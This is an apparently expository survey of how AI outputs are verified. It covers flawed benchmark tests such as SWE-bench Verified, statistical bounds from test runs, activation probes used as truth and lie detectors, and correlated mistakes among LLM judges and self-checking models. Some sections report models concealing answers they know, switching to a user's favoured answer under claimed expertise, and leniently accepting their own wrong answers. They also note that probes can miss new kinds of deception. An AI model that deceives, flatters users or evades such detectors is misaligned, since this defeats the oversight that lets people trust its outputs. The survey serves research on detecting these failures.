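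In the other eight cases the self-tests passed, but they used only solutions that the faulty check already allowed. For a bug in the web framework Django, the agent tested its verifier with a fix in one file and never tried a legitimate fix in another. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake, and neither would tests with wrong solutions, since a verifier can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition back to the task's instructions and trying solutions that differ in ways the task allows, but they have not tested this. They chose the 16 cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

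### Tests that refuse correct fixes

People also write tests that are too strict. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and runs tests from the project's own fix. OpenAI selected its 500 tasks in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, after three experts had reviewed each task to remove unfair tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the bug report didn't mention, and in 18.8% they tested features that it didn't ask for. In one task the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a model that fixes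 the bug but gives its function another name fails before the tests check the fix.

The reviewed tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't carry over to the other 362. But the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the best models at the time were failing only 19% of it. As the generator improves, verifier errors account for a larger share of rejections, as they do with language-model judges.

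Passing a flawed test can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. An overly strict test can therefore favour a model that has seen the original fix over one that solves the problem in a different way.

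OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, weak tests were the main problem human reviewers named most often.

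### Learning from the interpreter

An interpreter is an oracle for questions about what a program prints, because the right answer is whatever the interpreter prints. Small models often learn from answers written by larger ones, and *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) tested whether an interpreter could replace the larger model.

Schröder had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, write short Lua programs and predict the output of each one four times. If at least one prediction was wrong, the program went into a training pool with the interpreter's output as its label. In each round, Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool, then used it to write the next programs. The pool grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100 over three rounds. Schröder ran the whole process four times.

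On a new exam of 2,340 programs, average accuracy rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, then 13.8%, and finally 16.7%. The method needed the interpreter's labels. Taking the majority answer from four of the original model's own predictions gave only 8.1%. When a prediction was wrong, the interpreter supplied the right answer, which was more useful than a bare rejection because the model could learn from programs it never predicted correctly.

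The result has other limits. The first round brought no clear gain, so the experiment missed the success criteria that Schröder had registered for this exam. Training once on 2,100 programs proposed by the original model gave 14.6%, and the 2.1-point difference from the three-round version could be due to chance. The original model also scored at least 47.3% when it could reason before answering, so training improved its quick predictions without taking it beyond what it could already do by reasoning. Similar methods showed no gain on tasks in real software projects, where someone has to decide what the program should do.

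### What do 300 passed tests show?

Running a program on random inputs can put a limit on its failure rate if the expected outputs are correct. Suppose a program fails on a share ε of the inputs that its users will supply. The probability that it passes n tests drawn at random from those inputs is (1 − ε)^n. This probability falls to 5% when ε is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer whose program passes all n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 3/n of inputs, which is 1% for 300 tests.

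Valentin and colleagues prove the same bound for comparisons between programs. If 299 random comparisons show no disagreement, the programs disagree at most 1% of the time, again with 95% confidence. But they could still all be wrong in the same way.

The probability that a program is correct after passing the tests also depends on how often the generator writes correct programs, so the 95% does not measure it. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes all 300 tests about 5% of the time, while a correct one always passes, so a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by about 20. If half of the generator's programs are correct and the other half fail on 1% of inputs, 95% of those that pass are correct. If only one in 20 is correct, the figure is 52%.

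The bound also requires the developer to choose a single program before running the tests. If a model writes 100 programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, about five will pass all 300 tests. A system that keeps generating programs until one passes therefore needs a fresh set of tests for that program. The same is true if the model has used the test results to repair its program.

The bound also does not extend to other kinds of input. If the developer draws interest rates between 1% and 20%, the textbook loan function will pass every test and still crash on an interest-free loan. Even if the developer samples from real loans and one in 1,000 of them is interest-free, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 tests includes one.

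The bound also depends on the expected outputs being correct. If they come from a flat-rate calculator, 300 passes show only that the function almost always agrees with that calculator. If the developer checks the doubling relation instead, 300 passes show only that doubling the loan almost always doubles the payment. The flat-rate function also satisfies that relation, even though it gets nearly every payment wrong.

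## What can a probe of a model's internal states add?

A proof or a test run can't assess the claim that a named bank charged 6% in March 2019 unless someone supplies the bank's rate. A probe can score the claim without that rate, because it estimates whether the sentence is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The developer needs access to those numbers, which usually means using a model with downloadable weights. That model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer, so a developer can run a closed model's answer through an open model and probe the open model.

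### How to train a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer works on. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on it in these steps:

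1. They collected statements with known labels, half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They ran each statement through the model and saved the activation of the final token at one layer. That activation can draw on every earlier token, so it can reflect the whole sentence.
3. They subtracted the average activation and fitted a logistic regression on 70% of the statements. This gave one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers.
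4. To score a new statement, they multiplied each number by its weight, added the results to get a sum z, and converted z to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A sum of 2 gives 0.88.
5. They repeated this at every layer and measured the AUROC on the remaining 30% of the statements.

The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers often call a "truth direction". The language model itself doesn't change.

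A simpler method replaces the regression with a difference of means. The developer subtracts the average activations for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones and uses the result as the probe's weights. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correctness Is a Direction* with 50 labelled questions per task. Their results were within about two percentage points of those from a logistic regression trained on the same questions.

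They also showed that the direction depends heavily on the choice of examples. A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may or may not be truth. When they compared correct answers with empty ones, the direction mainly captured whether there was an answer. For Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy on four-option science questions was 27.6%, barely above chance. Comparing correct answers with incorrect ones raised this to 66.5%.

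### Probes without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. The developer writes each claim together with its negation, and the probe gives the claim a probability p⁺ and the negation a probability p⁻. Training looks for weights that minimise the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, because it is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero. Before training, the developer centres the activations of the claims and of the negations separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "not". The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the developer has to work that out some other way.

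Truth satisfies this formula, but so do other properties. Suppose a probe detects whether a claim about a loan agrees with the flat-rate calculation. It gives 1 to "the payment is 883.33" and 0 to "the payment is not 883.33", so its penalty is zero even though the first claim is false and the second is true. The same holds for any property that a claim has exactly when its negation lacks it, such as being what most people believe, as long as a linear probe can detect it. In the detection game, where pairs of negations made falsehoods learnable, the detector also received examples known to be true, but CCS has only the pairs.

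*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, an analysis of CCS, found this ambiguity in practice. Many probes at right angles to one another had a low penalty and high accuracy, so there were many "truth-like" features. Random probes were also more than 50% accurate, which makes 50% a misleading baseline. CCS found some property shared by different datasets, but the analysis could not establish that this property was what the model "believes".

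### A ceiling on what a probe can reveal

Activations depend only on the input text and the model's weights. If the bank charged 6% in one possible world and 7% in another, and nothing in the training data reflected the difference, the same training run would produce the same weights in both. The claim about the bank would then have the same activations and get the same probe score in both worlds, and that score can't be right in both. A better probe would not fix this, nor would another model trained on the same data.

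The labels used to train the probe can add information. A probe trained on the known rates of other banks might learn that large banks tended to charge 6%. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. The labels may explain some of that advantage, but they can't explain all of it, because a version with no labels for the statistic being estimated also beat the written answers.

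Even when the training data contained a fact, the model may not encode whether its answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts correctness with refusal. The model itself determines whether it refuses a question or invents an answer, so its late activations must contain that decision. Correctness depends on whether the answer matches the world, which the model need not represent. In the paper's experiments, a probe predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than the best predictor based on the prompt alone, and this gain was within the noise.

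### Can a probe beat the model's own answer?

A model may encode a fact it doesn't state, so a probe can be more accurate than the model's answer without exceeding the ceiling. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tests both parts of this argument. The experimenters fitted a probe on questions that a model answered honestly, then applied it to questions where the model concealed the correct answer. Every question had more than two options, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the false answer and choosing the other one. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the probe scored 0.891 at recognising the correct option, against a baseline of 0.360.

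The experimenters then tested the probe on a model treated with RMU, a procedure for removing knowledge. It scored 0.300, no better than the 0.339 expected for unknown items, although it still worked on control questions (0.751). So the probe recovered facts that a model withheld, but not facts that RMU had removed. A different kind of probe might still find some trace of the removed facts.

Models also give wrong answers without concealing anything. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" on every trial. Its preference for "yes" over "no" was still stronger when the evidence supported the claim, but it never fell far enough to switch the answer to "no". On average, the preference was 4.6 standard deviations above the switching point. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell as this offset grew, and beyond about two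 standard deviations it was no better than chance.

A developer could correct this kind of error without a probe, by comparing the probability of "yes" across claims instead of relying on each stated answer. A fair test therefore compares a probe with the model's output probabilities as well as its stated answers, and most of the probe's advantage then disappears. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a predictor that already used several output signals. This raised the AUROC by 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, where the predictor was already close to its maximum. On multiple-choice questions,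 the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596, respectively.

### A large gain over a weak baseline

Armstrong and colleagues reported a much larger advantage. On science questions, the direction for the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B separated correct options from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's own log-probabilities. They concluded that a model contains more information about correctness than its outputs reflect.

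But the baseline in this comparison was weak. It scored each option by the average log-probability of its words, which depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the answer is right. It did not involve prompting the model to choose from the full list of options. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this baseline picked the right answer only 29% to 40% of the time, and the direction beat it by 38 to 52 percentage points. This gap doesn't show that the model encodes more than its answers would reveal if it were prompted directly.

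Armstrong and colleagues found no such advantage in another test, which used open-ended trivia questions. The model wrote five answers to each question, and they used the direction to choose one. The chosen answers were 35.3% accurate, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. They attributed the result to the difference in format between short multiple-choice options and full sentences.

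Even if the AUROC of 0.693 is taken at face value, the score is a poor verifier. Suppose a developer accepts every option that scores above the midpoint between the average correct and average incorrect scores. Based on the published score distributions, this rule would accept about 64% of correct options and 36% of incorrect ones. Since one option in four was correct, only about 37% of the accepted options would be correct.

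### New kinds of statement

The directions that Armstrong and colleagues found for science questions and for TruthfulQA were almost at right angles in the Llama models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models with such results could still have a single representation of truth, because two probes can point in different directions even if a third direction would work for both datasets.

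They tested this with true and false statements of five types. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional ones, and the ethical ones came from an existing dataset. On Llama-3.3-70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of its own type, and it also did well on the other four types. Two further tests gave much worse results:

- In the sycophancy test, the model answered a science question and then saw it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, this counted as a lie. Probes trained on the five types had an AUROC of about 0.55. The labels in this test record whether the model abandoned its earlier answer, which could itself have been wrong.
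- In the pretence test, the prompt told the model to act as a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 here, and one that tracked what the user expected would be near 1. The actual figure was again about 0.55, which fits neither.

A probe trained on all the data did about as well on every dataset as the specialised probes. A general direction therefore exists in this model, but finding it required labelled examples of sycophancy and pretence. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data possible and warn that probes may still miss new kinds of deception.

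The similarity between a probe's direction and that of a second probe trained on the new domain predicts almost perfectly how well the first will transfer (R² = 0.98). But a developer needs labels from the new domain to train the second probe, and could then use that probe instead. Further training of the language model can also make a probe less reliable. Probes trained on four of the five types detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

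Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was already nearly perfect at layer 4 on new sentences of that form. On negated sentences, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they scored nearly every false sentence higher than nearly every true one. They scored "The city of Paris is not in France" as true, presumably because it pairs Paris with the correct country. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms. A developer who tested only affirmative sentences would have had no reason to choose a middle layer over an early one.

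Probes did worse at every layer on claims that take several steps to check. In one task, each claim listed five cities and gave the number that were in a particular country. A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on this task, and one trained on the task itself reached 0.82. A probe trained on arithmetic claims with two operations scored below 0.65 on claims with three, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13".

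In the arithmetic failures, the model apparently hadn't worked out the result in a form that a linear probe could use. It wasn't missing a fact, since the truth of a sum follows from its text. A calculator can check such a sum directly. The loan payment takes even more operations, so running the formula is a better check than using a probe. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

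### Fact-checking without looking anything up

Many probe studies use synthetic statements, and Servedio et al. (2025) argue that this limits how well the results carry over to text that a model writes itself. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 methods on nine datasets, including claims from real fact-checks and from long model-written passages. Almost all the trained methods learned from a single dataset of short claims about entities, so the other eight datasets tested whether they generalise.

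The paper's own method, INTRA, extends the basic probe. At each layer in the middle third of the model, it averages all the tokens' activations using learned weights, then applies a linear classifier. A final regression combines the layers' scores. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine datasets and three small open models, except for the last row, which is for GPT-4.1 alone.

| Method | Average AUROC |
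|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to the claim's wording | 0.688 |
| Asking the model, with worked examples | 0.720 |
| INTRA | 0.733 |
| Asking the model, with web search results | 0.775 |
| Asking GPT-4.1 | 0.840 |

INTRA was only slightly better than asking the same model, although it is faster because the model doesn't write out its reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B, it matched the version with web search in about a twentieth of the computing time, but it fell behind that version on the other two models. GPT-4.1, with no search and no probe, beat them all. Given the ceiling, we would expect this if the larger model had learned more of the facts.

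The comparison also includes a method called CCS, but Vazhentsev and colleagues adapted it to train on labelled claims. Its results (0.711, 0.530 and 0.731 on the three models) therefore don't show how well the label-free version works.

### Code in a new benchmark or language

Programs make a cleaner test because running them provides the labels. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs per problem. They then asked each model whether its own programs were correct and trained probes on the activations just before its answer. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests.

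They tested each probe on the kind of program it was trained on and on a different kind. Some tests switched between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. Others switched between Python, C++ and Java. The last column of the table shows how well the model's own probability of answering "yes" predicted correctness without a probe.

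| Model | Test programs | Probe trained on the same kind | Probe trained on another kind | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Three languages | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| gpt-oss | BigCodeBench | 0.649 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
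| gpt-oss | Three languages | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.691 |

The probes beat the probability of "yes" when the test programs resembled the training programs, though on BigCodeBench the gain was small or absent. When the test programs came from a different benchmark or language, the probes had no clear advantage in any row and did worse in three. Even the 0.035 lead for Qwen3-Coder across languages was not statistically significant.

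These figures also overstate how well a probe can choose between programs for the same problem. They pool programs from all problems, so a probe can score well by recognising hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only correct and incorrect programs for the same problem, every method had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 after a change of language. In best-of-N sampling, if a generator is right 40% of the time on a problem, choosing the better-scored of two programs with an AUROC of 0.6 raises this to 45%. The pooled AUROC of 0.790 would imply 54%.

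Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's "yes" or "no" verdict was right, using a probe that reads only the part of the activation that controls that verdict. To find that part, they searched for six dimensions that, when copied from one program's run into another's, changed the model's answer accordingly. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, this probe had an AUROC of 0.728, against 0.668 for the ordinary probe. It brought no such gain for gpt-oss. When Qwen3-Coder's probes were moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, both kinds had AUROCs below 0.5.

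### When can you believe a probe's probability?

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks outputs, so a high value doesn't guarantee that outputs scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, checked calibration. They trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3, an open reasoning model, would end its solutions to hard mathematics problems with the right answer. On new problems from the same sources, the probe's probabilities were well calibrated. Its AUROC was 0.81, only slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier that used features of the written text, such as the number and length of its sentences.

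Yet the probe missed many errors. Some of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions were on course for the right answer until one step ruined them, and the probe gave 81% of these a probability of at least 0.5. Other wrong solutions could still have reached the right answer at every point the experimenters checked, and the probe gave 47% of these a probability of at least 0.5.

A well-calibrated verifier can still make such misses when most solutions are right. If 72% of legal answers were right, a verifier that gave every legal answer a score of 0.72 would be calibrated, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it would accept all the wrong ones. Calibration over the whole set is also weak evidence about any one kind of error within it.

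A probe's probabilities can become wrong when the share of correct outputs changes. Ying et al. and Poulis et al. trained their probes on equal numbers of true and false statements. If such a probe is calibrated, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a statement is true. Now suppose only 20% of a generator's claims are true, but true claims and false claims each get the same spread of scores as before. The odds fall to 1 to 1, so a claim that scores 0.8 now has a 50% chance of being true. To make this correction, a developer must know what share of the claims is true.

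That share is not enough if the spread of scores also changes. The early-layer probes gave high scores to true sentences about Paris and to false negated ones, so a score of 0.9 indicated truth in the first case and falsehood in the second. The same problem could affect the claim about the bank's 2019 rate. A probe trained on cities and countries might give that claim a score of 0.8, but the number reflects how often statements about cities with similar scores were true. More labelled statements about cities would make it more precise for cities, but would not show how often such a score is right for bank rates.

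## Do verifiers built from similar models make the same mistakes?

A developer who doubts one checker can add a second and accept only the answers that both accept. This helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose a bank charged 7% in March 2019, but a widely copied web page says 6%. Two models that learned from that page may both accept the false claim, in which case the second verdict adds nothing. The value of a second checker may therefore depend on its model family, training data and labels, as well as its accuracy.

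### How often do two checkers accept the same false claim?

Take a set of false claims. Let E₁ be 1 when the first checker accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second checker. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂, and the average of the product E₁E₂ is the share of false claims that both accept. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so this share equals f₁f₂ plus the covariance. A variable that is 1 with probability f and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)), and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. This gives the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to break down joint mistakes:

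P(both accept) = f₁f₂ + ρ · √(f₁(1 − f₁)) · √(f₂(1 − f₂)).

The first term is the rate at which both checkers would accept a false claim if their mistakes were independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. If each checker accepts 10% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 percentage points, so 3.7% get past both. With a correlation of 1, 10% get past both, because the second checker accepts every false claim that the first accepts.

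If each checker also rejects 10% of correct answers, one checker multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by 9, as before, and two independent checkers multiply them by 81. But if the two checkers' mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, on both correct and wrong answers, the multiplier is only about 23. For a generator that is right 40% of the time, precision rises from 86% with one checker to 94% with two correlated ones. A developer who assumed independence would claim 98%, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong would be more than three times what that figure implies.

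Correlated errors remain a problem even when the checkers are more accurate. If two checkers have the same false acceptance rate f, and their errors on false claims have correlation ρ, the second accepts a share f + ρ(1 − f) of the false claims that the first accepted. With a correlation of 0.3, this share is 37% when f is 10% and 31% when f is 1%. If the checkers were independent, the shares would be 10% and 1%.

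Two checkers can make correlated mistakes even when those mistakes have no common origin. Suppose 27% of the false claims are tricky, each checker independently accepts 37% of the tricky ones, and neither accepts any of the others. Each checker then accepts 10% of all false claims and both accept 3.7%, which gives a correlation of 0.3. A high correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that two checkers learned the same falsehood.

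### Nine judges and about two votes

With more than two checkers, correlation limits how much information the extra votes add. If k judges make mistakes with an average pairwise correlation φ, the average of their votes varies about as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. This is the formula that Ma and colleagues used for correlated software tests, so however many judges join the panel, the result never exceeds 1/φ.

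Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the label most of them chose counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The first five judges alone were worth 1.96.

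The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation, the majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates was right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need labels to know which model was best.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of these. Their agreement was informative, since the average judge was right on only 67.5% of all pairs. But independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous pairs, while these were wrong on 9.1%. This error rate has to be measured directly and can't be calculated from the figure of 2.18 votes, because correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often all nine are wrong together.

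Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with most annotators on such a pair isn't clearly wrong. The ambiguity explains only part of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes. When the same judges chose the better of two answers in RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed correct choices, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

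Kohli also checked whether the judges' mistakes were correlated just because they struggled with the same hard items. Shuffling each judge's mistakes among items with similar levels of human disagreement reduced the average correlation to 0.06, so difficulty for people accounts for little of the original 0.391. This test would not detect any items that are hard for language models but easy for people. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

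### A model that checks its own answers

The verifier most similar to a generator is the generator itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this case with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh context, judged whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

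A model with such a high rate may accept almost any answer. To test this, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without revealing which model had written which answer. They fitted a regression to the 122,364 verdicts, with terms for how lenient each verifier was and how acceptable each generator's mistakes were. The table shows a verifier's remaining tendency to accept its own mistakes as an odds ratio. The last column converts this ratio into the share of its own mistakes a verifier would accept if it accepted half of comparable mistakes by other models.

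| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own mistakes | Own mistakes accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% |

Part of this tendency is that models accept their own answers more often, right or wrong. In a second test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers about 10 points more often than others' correct ones. The difference between the two preferences averaged 7.1 points, but ranged from 26 for Gemma to −7 for Phi-4. This is fair evidence that models in general favour their own wrong answers more than their own correct ones, but little evidence that any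 single model does.

Hiding the original answer did not help much. When a model solved a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the mistake or gave a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases, and only about 8% of the new answers were right. The model was evidently misreading the image in the same way both times, and would have done so even without a preference for its own wording.

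Self-checking worked better when the model was asked a narrower question. In a procedure called MirageCheck, the model answers again without seeing its first answer, and any difference between the two answers becomes a specific question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. The model answers that question with both earlier answers hidden, then picks the earlier answer that fits what it observed. Across all models and datasets, this reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from about 84% to 62%. Acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by roughly 1.6, up from 1.15, so even the improved self-check was a weak verifier.

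Models are better at checking their own work in mathematics. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how often Gemma 3 models correctly judged solutions without a reference answer. They used 60 competition mathematics questions and 60 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The ranges in the table come from four prompts.

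| Verifier | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 81–89% | 53–60% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 90–94% | 68–90% |

The mathematics figures overstate how well the verifier works, because the smaller model solves about 76% of a similar set of questions, and a verifier that accepted everything would probably score near 76% as well. A balanced sample of puzzle solutions is a better test. The smaller model accepted 26 of 50 correct solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by only 1.2. After one round of training on preferences derived from its own verdicts, it accepted 31 correct and 9 wrong solutions, which raised the multiplier to 3.4. The sample is small, but the original verdicts evidently contained some usable information.

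Qi and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from the same model, and accuracy changed by less than two points for every model, prompt and task. Taking a majority reduces errors that vary by chance, but these models repeated most of their mistakes each time.

### Judges and the models they resemble

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

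Such coincidences matter for a judge that solves the problem itself and compares results, as many language-model verifiers do, because it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Suppose the judge also gets wrong half of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If their wrong answers on those questions match 60% of the time, the judge accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers, compared with 17% if they match only by chance, about a third of the time.

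Kim and colleagues showed the effect by taking the most accurate model from each company as a judge and grading all the other models against its answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A team that uses its best model to grade a stronger one will therefore tend to underrate the stronger model.

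A shared company or architecture explains only part of the agreement. Coming from the same company raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points in the first collection and 6.6 in the second, and a shared architecture raised it by 7.6 in the second. In the first collection, the rate also rose with accuracy, by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, so two strong models from different companies could easily share more wrong answers than two weak ones from the same company.

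Two features of multiple-choice tests may inflate these numbers. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models, so 33% is a low baseline. And when the answer key is wrong, two models that both choose the right option count as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because mistakes in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

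### Do probes, other families or other designs help?

Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, probes of their activations could be more independent than their outputs. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets. At the usual threshold, where "yes" is more likely than "no", both models accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because many of the models are biased toward "yes". To compare the models with their probes more fairly, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted each model's threshold so that it accepted as many claims as its probe did.

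| Share of false claims | Outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkers accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected if mistakes were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |

These probes used the difference of means between true and false claims. They cut joint acceptance by about a third, but almost all of the reduction came from better accuracy. The correlation between two probes' mistakes was 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the models' outputs. Logistic-regression probes gave a similar reduction, from 14.5% to 8.8%, but their mistakes were clearly more correlated than the outputs' mistakes. The probes learned from labelled claims, while the models answered without examples, so some of the gain comes from the labels.

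The probes in a pair might also have been alike because they learned from the same labeled claims. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.043 for logistic probes and did not fall for difference-of-means probes. The labels were therefore a minor source of shared error here, although both halves came from the same datasets and could contain the same systematic mistakes.

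Choosing models from different families is a more common precaution. With difference-of-means probes, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The makeup of the sample happens to explain part of this. Two of the five families contained a single model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and both were less accurate than average. But even among the other three families, joint acceptance fell by 0.9 points with one kind of probe and not at all with the other. Joint acceptance for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a pair on labelled claims is far more informative than knowing which companies made the two models. Kohli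 found much the same with written verdicts. The correlation between judges was only 0.047 higher within families than across them. The three most correlated pairs were all cross-family, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These results come from verifiers that make many mistakes, and the formula implies that correlation matters more for accurate ones. If two verifiers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept by about a sixth. If each accepts 1%, the same change reduces that share by more than a quarter. Using verifiers from different model families could therefore help more when the verifiers are very accurate, provided their mistakes still differ by family.

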